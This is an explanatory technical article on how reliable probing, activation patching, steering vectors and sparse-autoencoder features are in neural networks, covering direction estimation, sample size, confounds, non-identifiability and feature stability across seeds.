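# Reliability of Probing, Activation Patching and Steering in Neural Networks

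## What probing, patching and steering do, and what they assume

Probing, activation patching and steering are techniques for studying a trained neural network through its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another and records how the output changes. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run to shift the network's behaviour. Researchers use these techniques to detect what information a model holds, to find where in the network a behaviour comes from, and to change that behaviour without retraining.

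Probing, patching and steering are interpretability techniques. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. The techniques take little compute, but it is easy to read too much into their results. More recently, researchers have asked whether they can use the geometry of a model's internal states to predict where such interventions will succeed.

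### Activations and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

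hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output

The vector at each layer and position is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value h at one layer and one token position is an activation, or state. Information that an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

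Probing, patching and steering all require choosing a layer and a token position, and the obvious position is not always the right one. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) found that models store part of a text's sentiment at commas, full stops and neutral nouns, away from the emotional words.

The individual numbers in h have no special significance either. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would give a model that behaves identically. It therefore makes sense to look for a direction in the space that represents sentiment, rather than one of the d coordinates.

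### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the activations are supposed to represent. On the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a fixed direction v in activation space, a vector of length one, and an activation is a weighted sum of such directions:

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

Here x₁ is the strength of the first feature on this input, and so on. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the way a network stores features is linear. The network may need a lot of nonlinear computation to work out whether a review is favourable, but the hypothesis only concerns how it stores the answer. If it stores the answer along a direction v, a later layer or a researcher can recover it in one step with the dot product v·h.

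A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, and text presumably has far more properties than that. But if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fits grows exponentially with d. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

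The price is interference. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes out what a dot product recovers when directions overlap:

vᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ) xⱼ, summed over all other features j

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31, so an absent feature still reads as 0.31 when its neighbour is fully present. The network can tolerate this overlap if the features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. The overlap is more of a problem for the researcher, because a dot product with the sentiment direction may slightly reflect another feature, and steering along that direction may change another feature too.

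Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### One film review, three procedures

Tigges and colleagues applied all three techniques to the same feature, sentiment, in the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models. They built short reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The model should then favour a word like "great". If "horrible" and "hated" fill the two slots instead, it should favour "terrible". The difference between the two words' logits shows which one the model favours.

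A linear probe computes a score from the activation:

score = w·h + b

The researcher collects activations at the adjective from many labelled reviews and fits the weights w and the offset b so that favourable reviews score above zero and unfavourable ones below. A logistic function can turn the score into a probability. Fitting does not change the network or use the network's own output.

A patch needs two runs. Let run A be the favourable review and run B the unfavourable one, with the same number of tokens. The researcher saves the activation from run A, starts run B again, and at the chosen layer and position makes the replacement

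h_B ← h_A

after which the network carries on as usual. Suppose the logit difference is +4 in run A and −4 in run B, and the patch brings run B to +2. The patch has then recovered six of the eight units between the two runs, or 75%. This kind of patch carries over everything in the activation, including which adjective it was. To test sentiment alone, Tigges and colleagues replaced only the part of h_B that lies along the sentiment direction v and left the rest as it was.

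Steering adds a multiple of a direction to whatever the activation happens to be:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. Tigges and colleagues had a model continue a positive review ("I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it"). As they added larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction, the continuations became steadily more negative but stayed mostly coherent.

Patching and steering along a direction both change the sentiment coordinate. Patching sets it to a value that the model produced on a real review, while steering adds the same amount whatever the starting value, so a large enough α can push the activation beyond anything that ordinary text produces.

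The formulas also imply that steering by αv changes a probe's score by exactly α(w·v) at the point of intervention, even if no later layer responds to the change. The change in score is therefore no evidence about the model's behaviour, and one has to examine the output to assess that.

### How far the linear assumption holds

Linear probes and steering vectors assume that a feature lies along a direction, whereas patching a whole activation does not require this assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are.

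The strong version is false. The survey lists features with other shapes. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit additions lie on a spiral in three other language models. Researchers have also found a recurrent network that represents token position in concentric layers.

Many examples support the weak version, including the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. But no counterexample can refute it, because it covers only "some" features and any counterexample can be excluded from them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim about linear representation should always name the model, the location in the network, the feature and the dataset.

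In a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear representation. But probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, so the board was linearly readable in those terms. Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear structure for common pairings such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones such as company and chief executive.

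Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture forces linear structure, because attention blocks and the final matrix read the residual stream through linear maps, so whatever passes through them must sit in a fixed subspace. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage in place of the linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With other random seeds, the model found a linearly readable solution, so a nonlinear output stage allows nonlinear structure but does not require it.

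The experiment is persuasive about the role of the output stage, but the theorem covers only features that some linear map can already recover, and it does not show how many features are like that. The main theoretical results surveyed by Lee and colleagues also apply to the last layer, whereas in experiments the clearest linear structure and the most effective interventions are mostly in the middle layers. Nobody has explained this mismatch. It is therefore not safe to assume that any particular feature is linear without testing it.

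### Four different claims

Suppose a researcher reports having found "the sentiment direction" in a model. That could mean any of four things:

- One can read the sentiment of a review from the activations.
- The model uses what lies along that direction when it produces its output.
- The effect measured under intervention is one that the network also produces by itself, on ordinary text.
- The intervention will work on reviews that the researcher has not tried.

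Each claim needs its own evidence. Probe accuracy on held-out reviews supports only the claim that the information can be read from the activations. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it.

To show that a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. When Tigges and colleagues deleted the component along the sentiment direction, one of the Pythia models lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real film reviews. It lost 36% when they deleted the component only at the commas. These drops are good evidence that the model relies on this direction.

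Other properties that a probe can read do much worse. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Deleting the features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped up to 27% of the True/False answers. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and measured the effect on the other, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%. The probe-only features therefore affect the answers, but less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

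Steering can fail even where a probe succeeds. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) found that probes could tell from the activations which geometric constraint applied in a problem. At the layer where the probe worked best, patching in activations from an uncorrupted run restored the probe's original prediction in 44 to 58% of cases. But steering along the difference between the average activations of two classes changed the model's answer in at most 7% of cases, and random directions did about as well. The patching result is weak evidence that the model uses the constraint information, because it concerns the probe's prediction rather than the model's answer.

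Steering can also work when decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents tasks on which a vector steers the model even though standard tools for translating activations into words do not recover the answer.

Researchers most often leave untested the claim that an effect comes from the network's normal computation. An intervention can change the output by putting the network into a state that no real input would produce, which activates computation that is normally inactive. Tigges and colleagues worried about this when steering, but were reassured because the change was smooth and agreed with their patching results. Patching can have the same problem, as Zhao notes, because a value taken from one run may not fit the context of another. A more direct check is to compare the intervention's effect with the effect of actually changing the input. *Decoding Task Progress from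 VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into actions, scores steering by how closely the steered actions match those the model takes when the input is changed.

A direction's effect can be much weaker on new kinds of input. Tigges and colleagues found their most effective direction with distributed alignment search, which learns what to patch by gradient descent. Patching along it reversed the model's classification of 100% of the template film reviews, including ones with adjectives that had not been used to find the direction. On real one-sentence reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, it reversed 53.5%, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. These were the easier reviews, because the researchers had first removed the 17% that the model misclassified without any intervention.

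## Estimating a feature's direction from examples

To patch or steer along a sentiment direction, researchers first estimate that direction from examples. They write n texts that show the feature and n that do not, run the model on them, and save each text's activation at one layer and token position. This gives two sets of n points in d-dimensional space. Several standard methods compute a single vector from the two sets, and the resulting vectors often differ.

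### Four estimators

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the two classes. The simplest estimator is the difference of means:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that for paired examples, the mean difference between positive and negative activations is the single vector that, when added to every negative activation, minimizes the average squared distance to its positive partner. The theorem concerns distances between activations, so it does not guarantee that this vector changes the model's output the most.

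Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for the direction that best separates the classes. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations within a class vary and which coordinates vary together:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of interpretability methods, notes that linear discriminant analysis (LDA) assumes both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) points out that LDA gives the same direction as the difference of means if the activations vary equally in every direction.

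Otherwise the difference of means and the LDA direction can differ a lot. Suppose there are only two coordinates, and sentiment moves the first by 1 and doesn't affect the second. Both have noise of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means is (1, 0), and it classifies about 69% of examples correctly. LDA returns a multiple of (1, −0.9), which classifies about 87% correctly because subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first. But it describes the difference between the classes less accurately, and steering along it also lowers the second coordinate, which is unrelated to sentiment.

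Logistic regression finds the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. Examples far on the correct side of the boundary hardly affect the result, while the difference of means counts every example equally. With fewer examples than dimensions, many different directions usually separate the training data perfectly, and the penalty largely determines which one is found. Im and Li show that when the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent is close to the direction of the difference of means. Further training can move the weights away from that direction.

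The first principal component is the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. Computing it on all the activations makes no use of the labels, so it may reflect topic or length if these vary more than sentiment does. In Im and Li's illustration, every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v*, yet the first principal component is almost perpendicular to v*. Applying the method to the differences within pairs does not help here, because the differences are identical and so have no variance.

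Another variant, in the steering library *EasySteer* (2025), first subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its examples. This puts the points at +v*/2 and −v*/2, so the first principal component lies along v*. The component's sign is arbitrary, so *EasySteer* flips the vector if the positive examples score lower on it than the negative ones. Without that step, two components can point in opposite directions even though they describe the same axis.

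In real models, the methods can find nearly perpendicular directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that predicts whether the model will follow the developer's instruction or the user's when the two conflict. At their best layers, the difference of means reached 81% accuracy, logistic regression 92% and LDA 97%. But the average absolute cosine was only 0.30 between LDA and logistic regression, 0.07 between logistic regression and the difference of means, and 0.02 between LDA and the difference of means. For two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 0.01.

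On a subset of four conflicts, the LDA direction separated the classes best, but steering with it raised compliance with the developer from 13% to only 16%. Steering with the average of four logistic regression directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%.

Im and Li compared the estimators as steering vectors on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the difference of means did best on all seven. For refusal, the average probability of the intended answer was 88%, against 79% for the classifier and about 64% for the principal component of the differences. Part of the gap may come from the vectors' lengths. The principal components had length one, while the difference of means kept its natural length, and Im and Li tried the same multipliers, up to 3, on both. The result is good evidence for the difference of means as a ready-made steering vector, but weaker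 evidence that its direction is better.

### How many examples are enough

Even the difference of means is only an estimate. Let δ be the true difference between the class averages, which one would get from unlimited data. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) that Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use compares its squared length with the variance of the two classes, summed over all coordinates:

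SNR = ‖δ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

With n independent examples per class, the estimate is δ + ε, where ε is sampling error. Averaging n examples divides the variance by n, so the expected squared length of the error is

E‖ε‖² = (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋) / n = ‖δ‖² / (n·SNR)

If the noise is spread over many dimensions, ε is nearly perpendicular to δ. The two are then the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the estimate is the long side. The cosine between the estimate and δ is therefore

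cos ≈ ‖δ‖ / √(‖δ‖² + ‖ε‖²) ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(n·SNR))

If the SNR is 0.01, then with 50 examples per class, n·SNR is 0.5 and the cosine is 1/√3, about 0.58. With 500, n·SNR is 5 and the cosine is about 0.91. Reaching 0.99 takes 5,000 examples per class.

High accuracy does not show that a direction is well estimated, because classification can be almost perfect even at an SNR of 0.01. In 4,000 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, the class averages are then nearly nine standard deviations apart along the true direction. Along an estimated direction whose cosine with the true one is 0.58, they are still about five standard deviations apart, which is enough to classify 99.5% of new examples correctly if the noise is Gaussian.

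To use the formula, a researcher also has to estimate the SNR. Calculating it directly from the measured difference of means gives a result that is too high, because sampling error adds about 1/n to the ratio. With 50 examples, a true SNR of 0.01 will typically come out as 0.03, and the formula then gives a cosine of 0.77 instead of 0.58. Subtracting 1/n from the estimated SNR corrects for this on average.

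The same error makes the vector too long in small samples. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that as the number of examples grew, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank and steering improved. The formula predicts both results, because more examples reduce the noise, which makes the vector shorter and its direction more accurate.

Pairing examples from the two classes can reduce the number needed. If both texts in a pair share a topic, most of the variation due to topic cancels in the difference. The noise in the estimate then depends on the variance of these differences, which can be much smaller than the sum of the two class variances.

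Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the link between SNR and accuracy on artificial activations with a known true direction. They mixed this direction with random subsets of other features, in 512 to 5,120 dimensions, and estimated it from 400 pairs in each of 6,000 runs. The rank correlation between SNR and the cosine to the true direction was 0.91. The formula implies a strong relationship when the number of examples is fixed, so the simulation mainly confirms the formula. In real models, they found that SNR also correlates with how well a vector steers.

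Outside a simulation nobody knows the true direction, but one can split the examples into two halves, estimate a direction from each, and compute the cosine between them. If r is this agreement, the same reasoning gives the cosine between the true direction and the estimate from all the examples:

cos ≈ √(2r / (1 + r))

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement for sentiment in four language models. They used pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, about the same topic, and kept all messages on a topic together when splitting the data. At the final token, agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. By the formula, the English estimates have a cosine of at least 0.92 with the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give,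 compared with about 0.43 for the worst Yoruba estimate.

These figures are rough because the study used only 15 topics for evaluation. In the model with the lowest Yoruba score, the agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 depending on the topics chosen. Even so, a probe at the same layer of that model classified 62.5% of Yoruba messages correctly, which is above chance. Said and colleagues also compared the two estimators and found that the difference of means was more reproducible than the logistic regression weights in all 23 comparisons.

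### Confounds do not average out

More examples reduce the sampling error, but they do nothing about a systematic difference between the two classes. Suppose the positive texts are more favourable than the negative ones and also longer. Let v be the sentiment direction and u the length direction, perpendicular to each other. The class averages then differ by

δ = a·v + b·u

where a and b are the sizes of the two differences. As n grows, the estimate approaches δ, and its cosine with v approaches a/√(a² + b²). If the two effects are equally large, the cosine never exceeds about 0.71. If length has twice the effect of sentiment, the limit is 0.45.

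A confound can also make the estimate look better. It adds b² to the squared length of δ, which raises the SNR, and it appears in both halves of the data, which raises their agreement. Said and colleagues found an example in AfroLlama, a model for African languages. When they averaged activations over all tokens, layer 2 had an agreement of 0.943 for Yoruba sentiment. But the estimated sentiment direction was nearly identical to the one for sentence length, with a cosine of 0.997.

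They therefore rejected any layer where the overlap with length was 0.15 or more. Varying this cut-off between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer they chose, or whether any layer qualified, in 8 of 24 cases. This kind of check also covers only the confounds that someone has thought of.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a broader check, training a classifier only on descriptions of the prompts, such as which type of instruction was in dispute and how each side had phrased it. This classifier predicted the winning instruction with 80% accuracy, so an activation probe with the same accuracy might have learned only the type of prompt. Their best probe was 17 percentage points more accurate and probably captured something more, but its direction may still partly represent the type of instruction.

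The best remedy is to design the examples so that the suspected confound is equally common in both classes. Even then, steering can have side effects if the model represents two features along overlapping directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

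### Different vectors, the same output

Suppose steering along an accurate, unconfounded direction makes a model's text more formal. Other vectors may have exactly the same effect, so a researcher can't conclude from this result that the direction is the model's only formality direction.

For a small change to an activation, the output changes approximately linearly:

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

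J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each coordinate of h. Its null space contains every vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. For any such vector,

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v, to first order. If the output depends only on the first two of three coordinates, for instance, one can add any amount of the third. The output then cannot identify v uniquely, and statisticians call v non-identifiable.

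The size of the null space depends on what one measures. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider all the logits. With about 50,000 logits and 4,000 coordinates, J could have full rank, and its null space would then contain only the zero vector. They argue that many directions have almost no effect in practice, but they did not measure this.

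The argument is much stronger for the measurements researchers usually make. Suppose they record one logit difference on each of 100 prompts in a model with 4,096 dimensions. These measurements impose at most 100 linear conditions on the vector, so at least 3,996 dimensions remain free.

### Testing the evidence for non-uniqueness

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried to demonstrate the effect in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For formality, politeness and humour, they computed the difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts and then added a random vector perpendicular to it. They generated text with each version and scored it by marker words and stylistic features. The average Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, was 0.08 for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, and they counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

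For formality, they also compared the original and altered vectors at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. At every strength, the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.022 in Qwen and 0.023 in Llama, and the confidence bands overlapped.

Such results could mean that both vectors steer equally well or that neither has any effect. Telling these apart requires the scores without steering, which none of the paper's tables gives. Zero strength is included only in a plot for formality, where the two curves have to meet at that point anyway because zero times either vector is zero.

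Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with the perpendicular vector alone, and the result makes the second explanation more likely. They report that this vector achieved 95 to 100% of the original vector's effect, but a vector in the null space should have no effect on its own. A random vector seems unlikely to make text as formal as the formality vector does, unless the scores are about the same with any vector or none.

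A random perpendicular vector is also a poor test of the theory. The researchers estimate that only 20 to 25% of its squared length lies in the null space, so most of it can still affect the output.

Their comparison of logits has a similar problem. They divided the change from adding the perpendicular vector by the change from replacing v with a random vector of the same length. This ratio would be zero if the perpendicular vector were in the null space. It was between 0.49 and 0.90 in all six cases, and they interpret values below 1 as support for equivalence. But replacing v removes one effect and adds another, so it should change the logits more. If all three vectors had equally large, unrelated effects, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is close to the observed average of 0.70.

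The results also varied within the paper, with d ranging from 0.21 to 0.63 when the researchers repeated the comparison in four kinds of context, including medical topics and emails. All 24 values were above the researchers' threshold for a negligible difference.

The claims also differ between versions. The abstract listed for ICLR 2026, under the title *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, gives the figure of 95 to 100% and lists four assumptions that would make the vector identifiable, including statistical independence between traits. The abstract of a longer version gives only "near-equivalent efficacy", and that version leaves testing whether such assumptions help in practice to future work.

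The mathematical argument holds despite these problems, but the experiments do not show that the equivalent vectors exist in these models. A better test would compute v₀ from the Jacobian and compare four conditions: no steering, v, v + v₀ and v₀ alone. If the theory is correct, v and v + v₀ will shift the scores equally, and v₀ alone will leave them unchanged.

### What non-uniqueness affects

Non-uniqueness mainly weakens claims about what a direction represents. If many vectors make text more formal, successful steering with one of them doesn't show that it is the model's representation of formality. The difference of means is still a well-defined summary of the examples, but showing that the model uses that direction requires other evidence.

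The choice among equivalent vectors matters less for control. Someone who only wants more formal text can use any of them, provided it works on the prompts and at the strengths they need. But the equivalence holds only to first order and for the outputs measured. Two vectors with similar effects on 100 prompts may have different effects at higher strengths or on new prompts, where the Jacobian is different.

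The choice of vector also matters if the same vector is used as a detector. If a researcher measures formality with the dot product v·h, replacing v with v + v₀ changes the measurement by v₀·h, which varies from text to text. Two vectors that are interchangeable for steering can therefore give different results when used to detect which texts are formal.

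## Using features from a sparse autoencoder

Unlike the difference of means, LDA and logistic regression, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples of a feature the researcher has already chosen. It learns thousands of directions from activations on ordinary text, and researchers then work out what each one might represent, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active. They can read, remove or steer with any direction. The main difficulty is that a second SAE trained on the same activations often learns different directions.

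### Training an SAE

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h, with d numbers, into a longer list z of F numbers, most of them zero:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from this list:

ĥ = b_dec + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_F v_F

Each vᵢ is a column of the decoder's weight matrix, usually scaled to length one. An SAE feature is an entry zᵢ together with its direction vᵢ, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. The main experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used d = 768 and F = 16,384, with only 64 features active at a time.

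Training adjusts both sets of weights by gradient descent to minimize

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the reconstruction loss. With more features than dimensions, an SAE could make this term zero without learning anything useful, so sparsity matters. In the standard design, σ sets negative values to zero and the penalty is the sum of the entries of z, known as an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has no penalty, and its σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Some features stop firing during training, and many recipes add another loss term that revives these "dead" features by making them reconstruct whatever the active ones missed.

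### Reading, removing and steering

Suppose an SAE rewrites one activation from a film review as 3 times a "praise" direction plus 1.2 times a "film" direction. The praise feature's value is its entry in z, which is 3. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.2, the activation's dot product with the praise direction would be 3 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 3.24, because it includes interference from the film direction. The encoder has its own weights and can learn to correct for this interference. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) therefore treats the encoder as a set of probes without known labels and uses the decoder's directions for steering.

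To remove a feature, one can subtract its contribution and leave the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h − zᵢvᵢ

Alternatively, one can set zᵢ to zero and replace h with the decoder's output. This also discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, about 11% of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, and it can put the network into a state that ordinary text would not produce. One should therefore compare the result with the full reconstruction, not with the original activation.

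Steering adds αvᵢ to the activation, as with any other direction. Some researchers instead clamp zᵢ to a fixed value. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, avoided clamping because it can strengthen a feature in texts where it is weak and weaken it where it is strong. One can also steer with several features at once by adding their directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this and uses random directions as a control.

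### How much changes with the random seed

The weights of an SAE start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed and counted how many features the SAEs shared.

Feature 17 in one SAE has no special relation to feature 17 in another, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing their features first. Paulo and Belrose computed the cosine between every direction in the first SAE and every direction in the second, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They did this once with the decoder weights and once with the encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

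By this definition, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test of how well it fit the feature. The feature's partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated. A single SAE can therefore miss meaningful features, so a feature's absence from the dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

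Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. It was higher among SAEs with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features, with 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. But these SAEs had half as many features as Paulo and Belrose's, the score doesn't take the encoder into account, and Song and colleagues had chosen the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Their result shows that careful training helps, but it doesn't rule out low overlap elsewhere.

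Sparse autoencoders with similar dictionaries can still activate different features on the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. Matched feature directions from different SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But when they ran two SAEs on the same activation, only 40% of the features active in either SAE were active in both, or about 23 of each SAE's 40. Because there are more feature directions than dimensions, several small sets of features can reconstruct an activation about equally well, and two encoders may select different sets. Allowing negative feature activations raised this overlap from 40% to 63% but made reconstruction slightly worse.

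### What the stable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues gave each feature its own stability score. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, chose one as the reference, and checked whether each of its features had a counterpart in each of the others with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

stability = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

A feature counted as stable if it scored at least 0.95 and unstable if it scored at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average score was 0.75. Longer training reduced the unstable share to around 8%, where it levelled off.

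To see which features matter for the model's predictions, the researchers deleted some from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Deleting the stable features still worsened both the predictions and the reconstruction far more. This is good evidence that stable features carry most of the predictive signal. The result is an average over all text, though, so an unstable feature may still matter for a rare behaviour.

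Stable and unstable features also tend to respond to different things. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring", such as "wr" at the start of a word, for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. They mentioned a "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

A plausible description doesn't guarantee that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and many features still received high interpretability scores. Very few of them recurred across seeds, so the problem was visible in the stability score but not in the descriptions.

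### The same subspace, different features

A feature may fail to recur because the new SAE has divided the same region of activation space differently. For example, given four perpendicular directions, one can choose four new perpendicular directions in the same four-dimensional space that each have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every old one. No feature would pass the 0.7 test, although both sets span the same subspace.

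Sparsity often rules out wrong directions, because they would need more active features to reconstruct the data. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example where sparsity fails to rule them out. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 with their own directions and 20 whose directions all lie in a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. Any two directions that span the plane can represent every vector in it, so little in an SAE's training favors the original 20.

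The SAEs trained on this data recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly with every seed. The features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly. But the subspaces that different SAEs learned for these features were much more alike than they would be by chance.

GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. The main dimensions spanned by one SAE's unstable features captured another SAE's unstable features almost as well as they captured the first's. However, this shared subspace is large. The unstable directions spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises the way their artificial example suggests.

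Concepts with several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, are a more specific source of ambiguity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAEs spread such concepts over many features, each covering part of the shape, so only the whole group represents the geometry. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that the usual training objective encourages this. Two directions are enough to describe a circle, but an SAE with extra directions around the circle can often describe a point with one active feature instead of two.

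In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that more crowded features tended to be more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. When they compared one stable and one unstable feature from Pythia-70M, the stable feature was the more crowded one 82% of the time. How often a feature fired predicted stability much less well, at 61%. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, especially in crowded regions, so the matches were not just arbitrary neighbours. Crowding alone is therefore not evidence that a group of features is ambiguous.

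### Raising stability with a weight penalty

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make SAEs more reproducible by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss:

λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

Because the decoder's directions had a fixed length of one, the penalty in practice affected only the encoder. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, by a criterion like Paulo and Belrose's.

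The penalty raised the share of features with a decoder match above 0.7 from an unusually low starting point of under 10% to about 50%. Lim and colleagues reached 64% in the same model without a weight penalty, using a dictionary half the size and requiring a match in both other seeds. The penalty may therefore have mainly compensated for a poor training setup.

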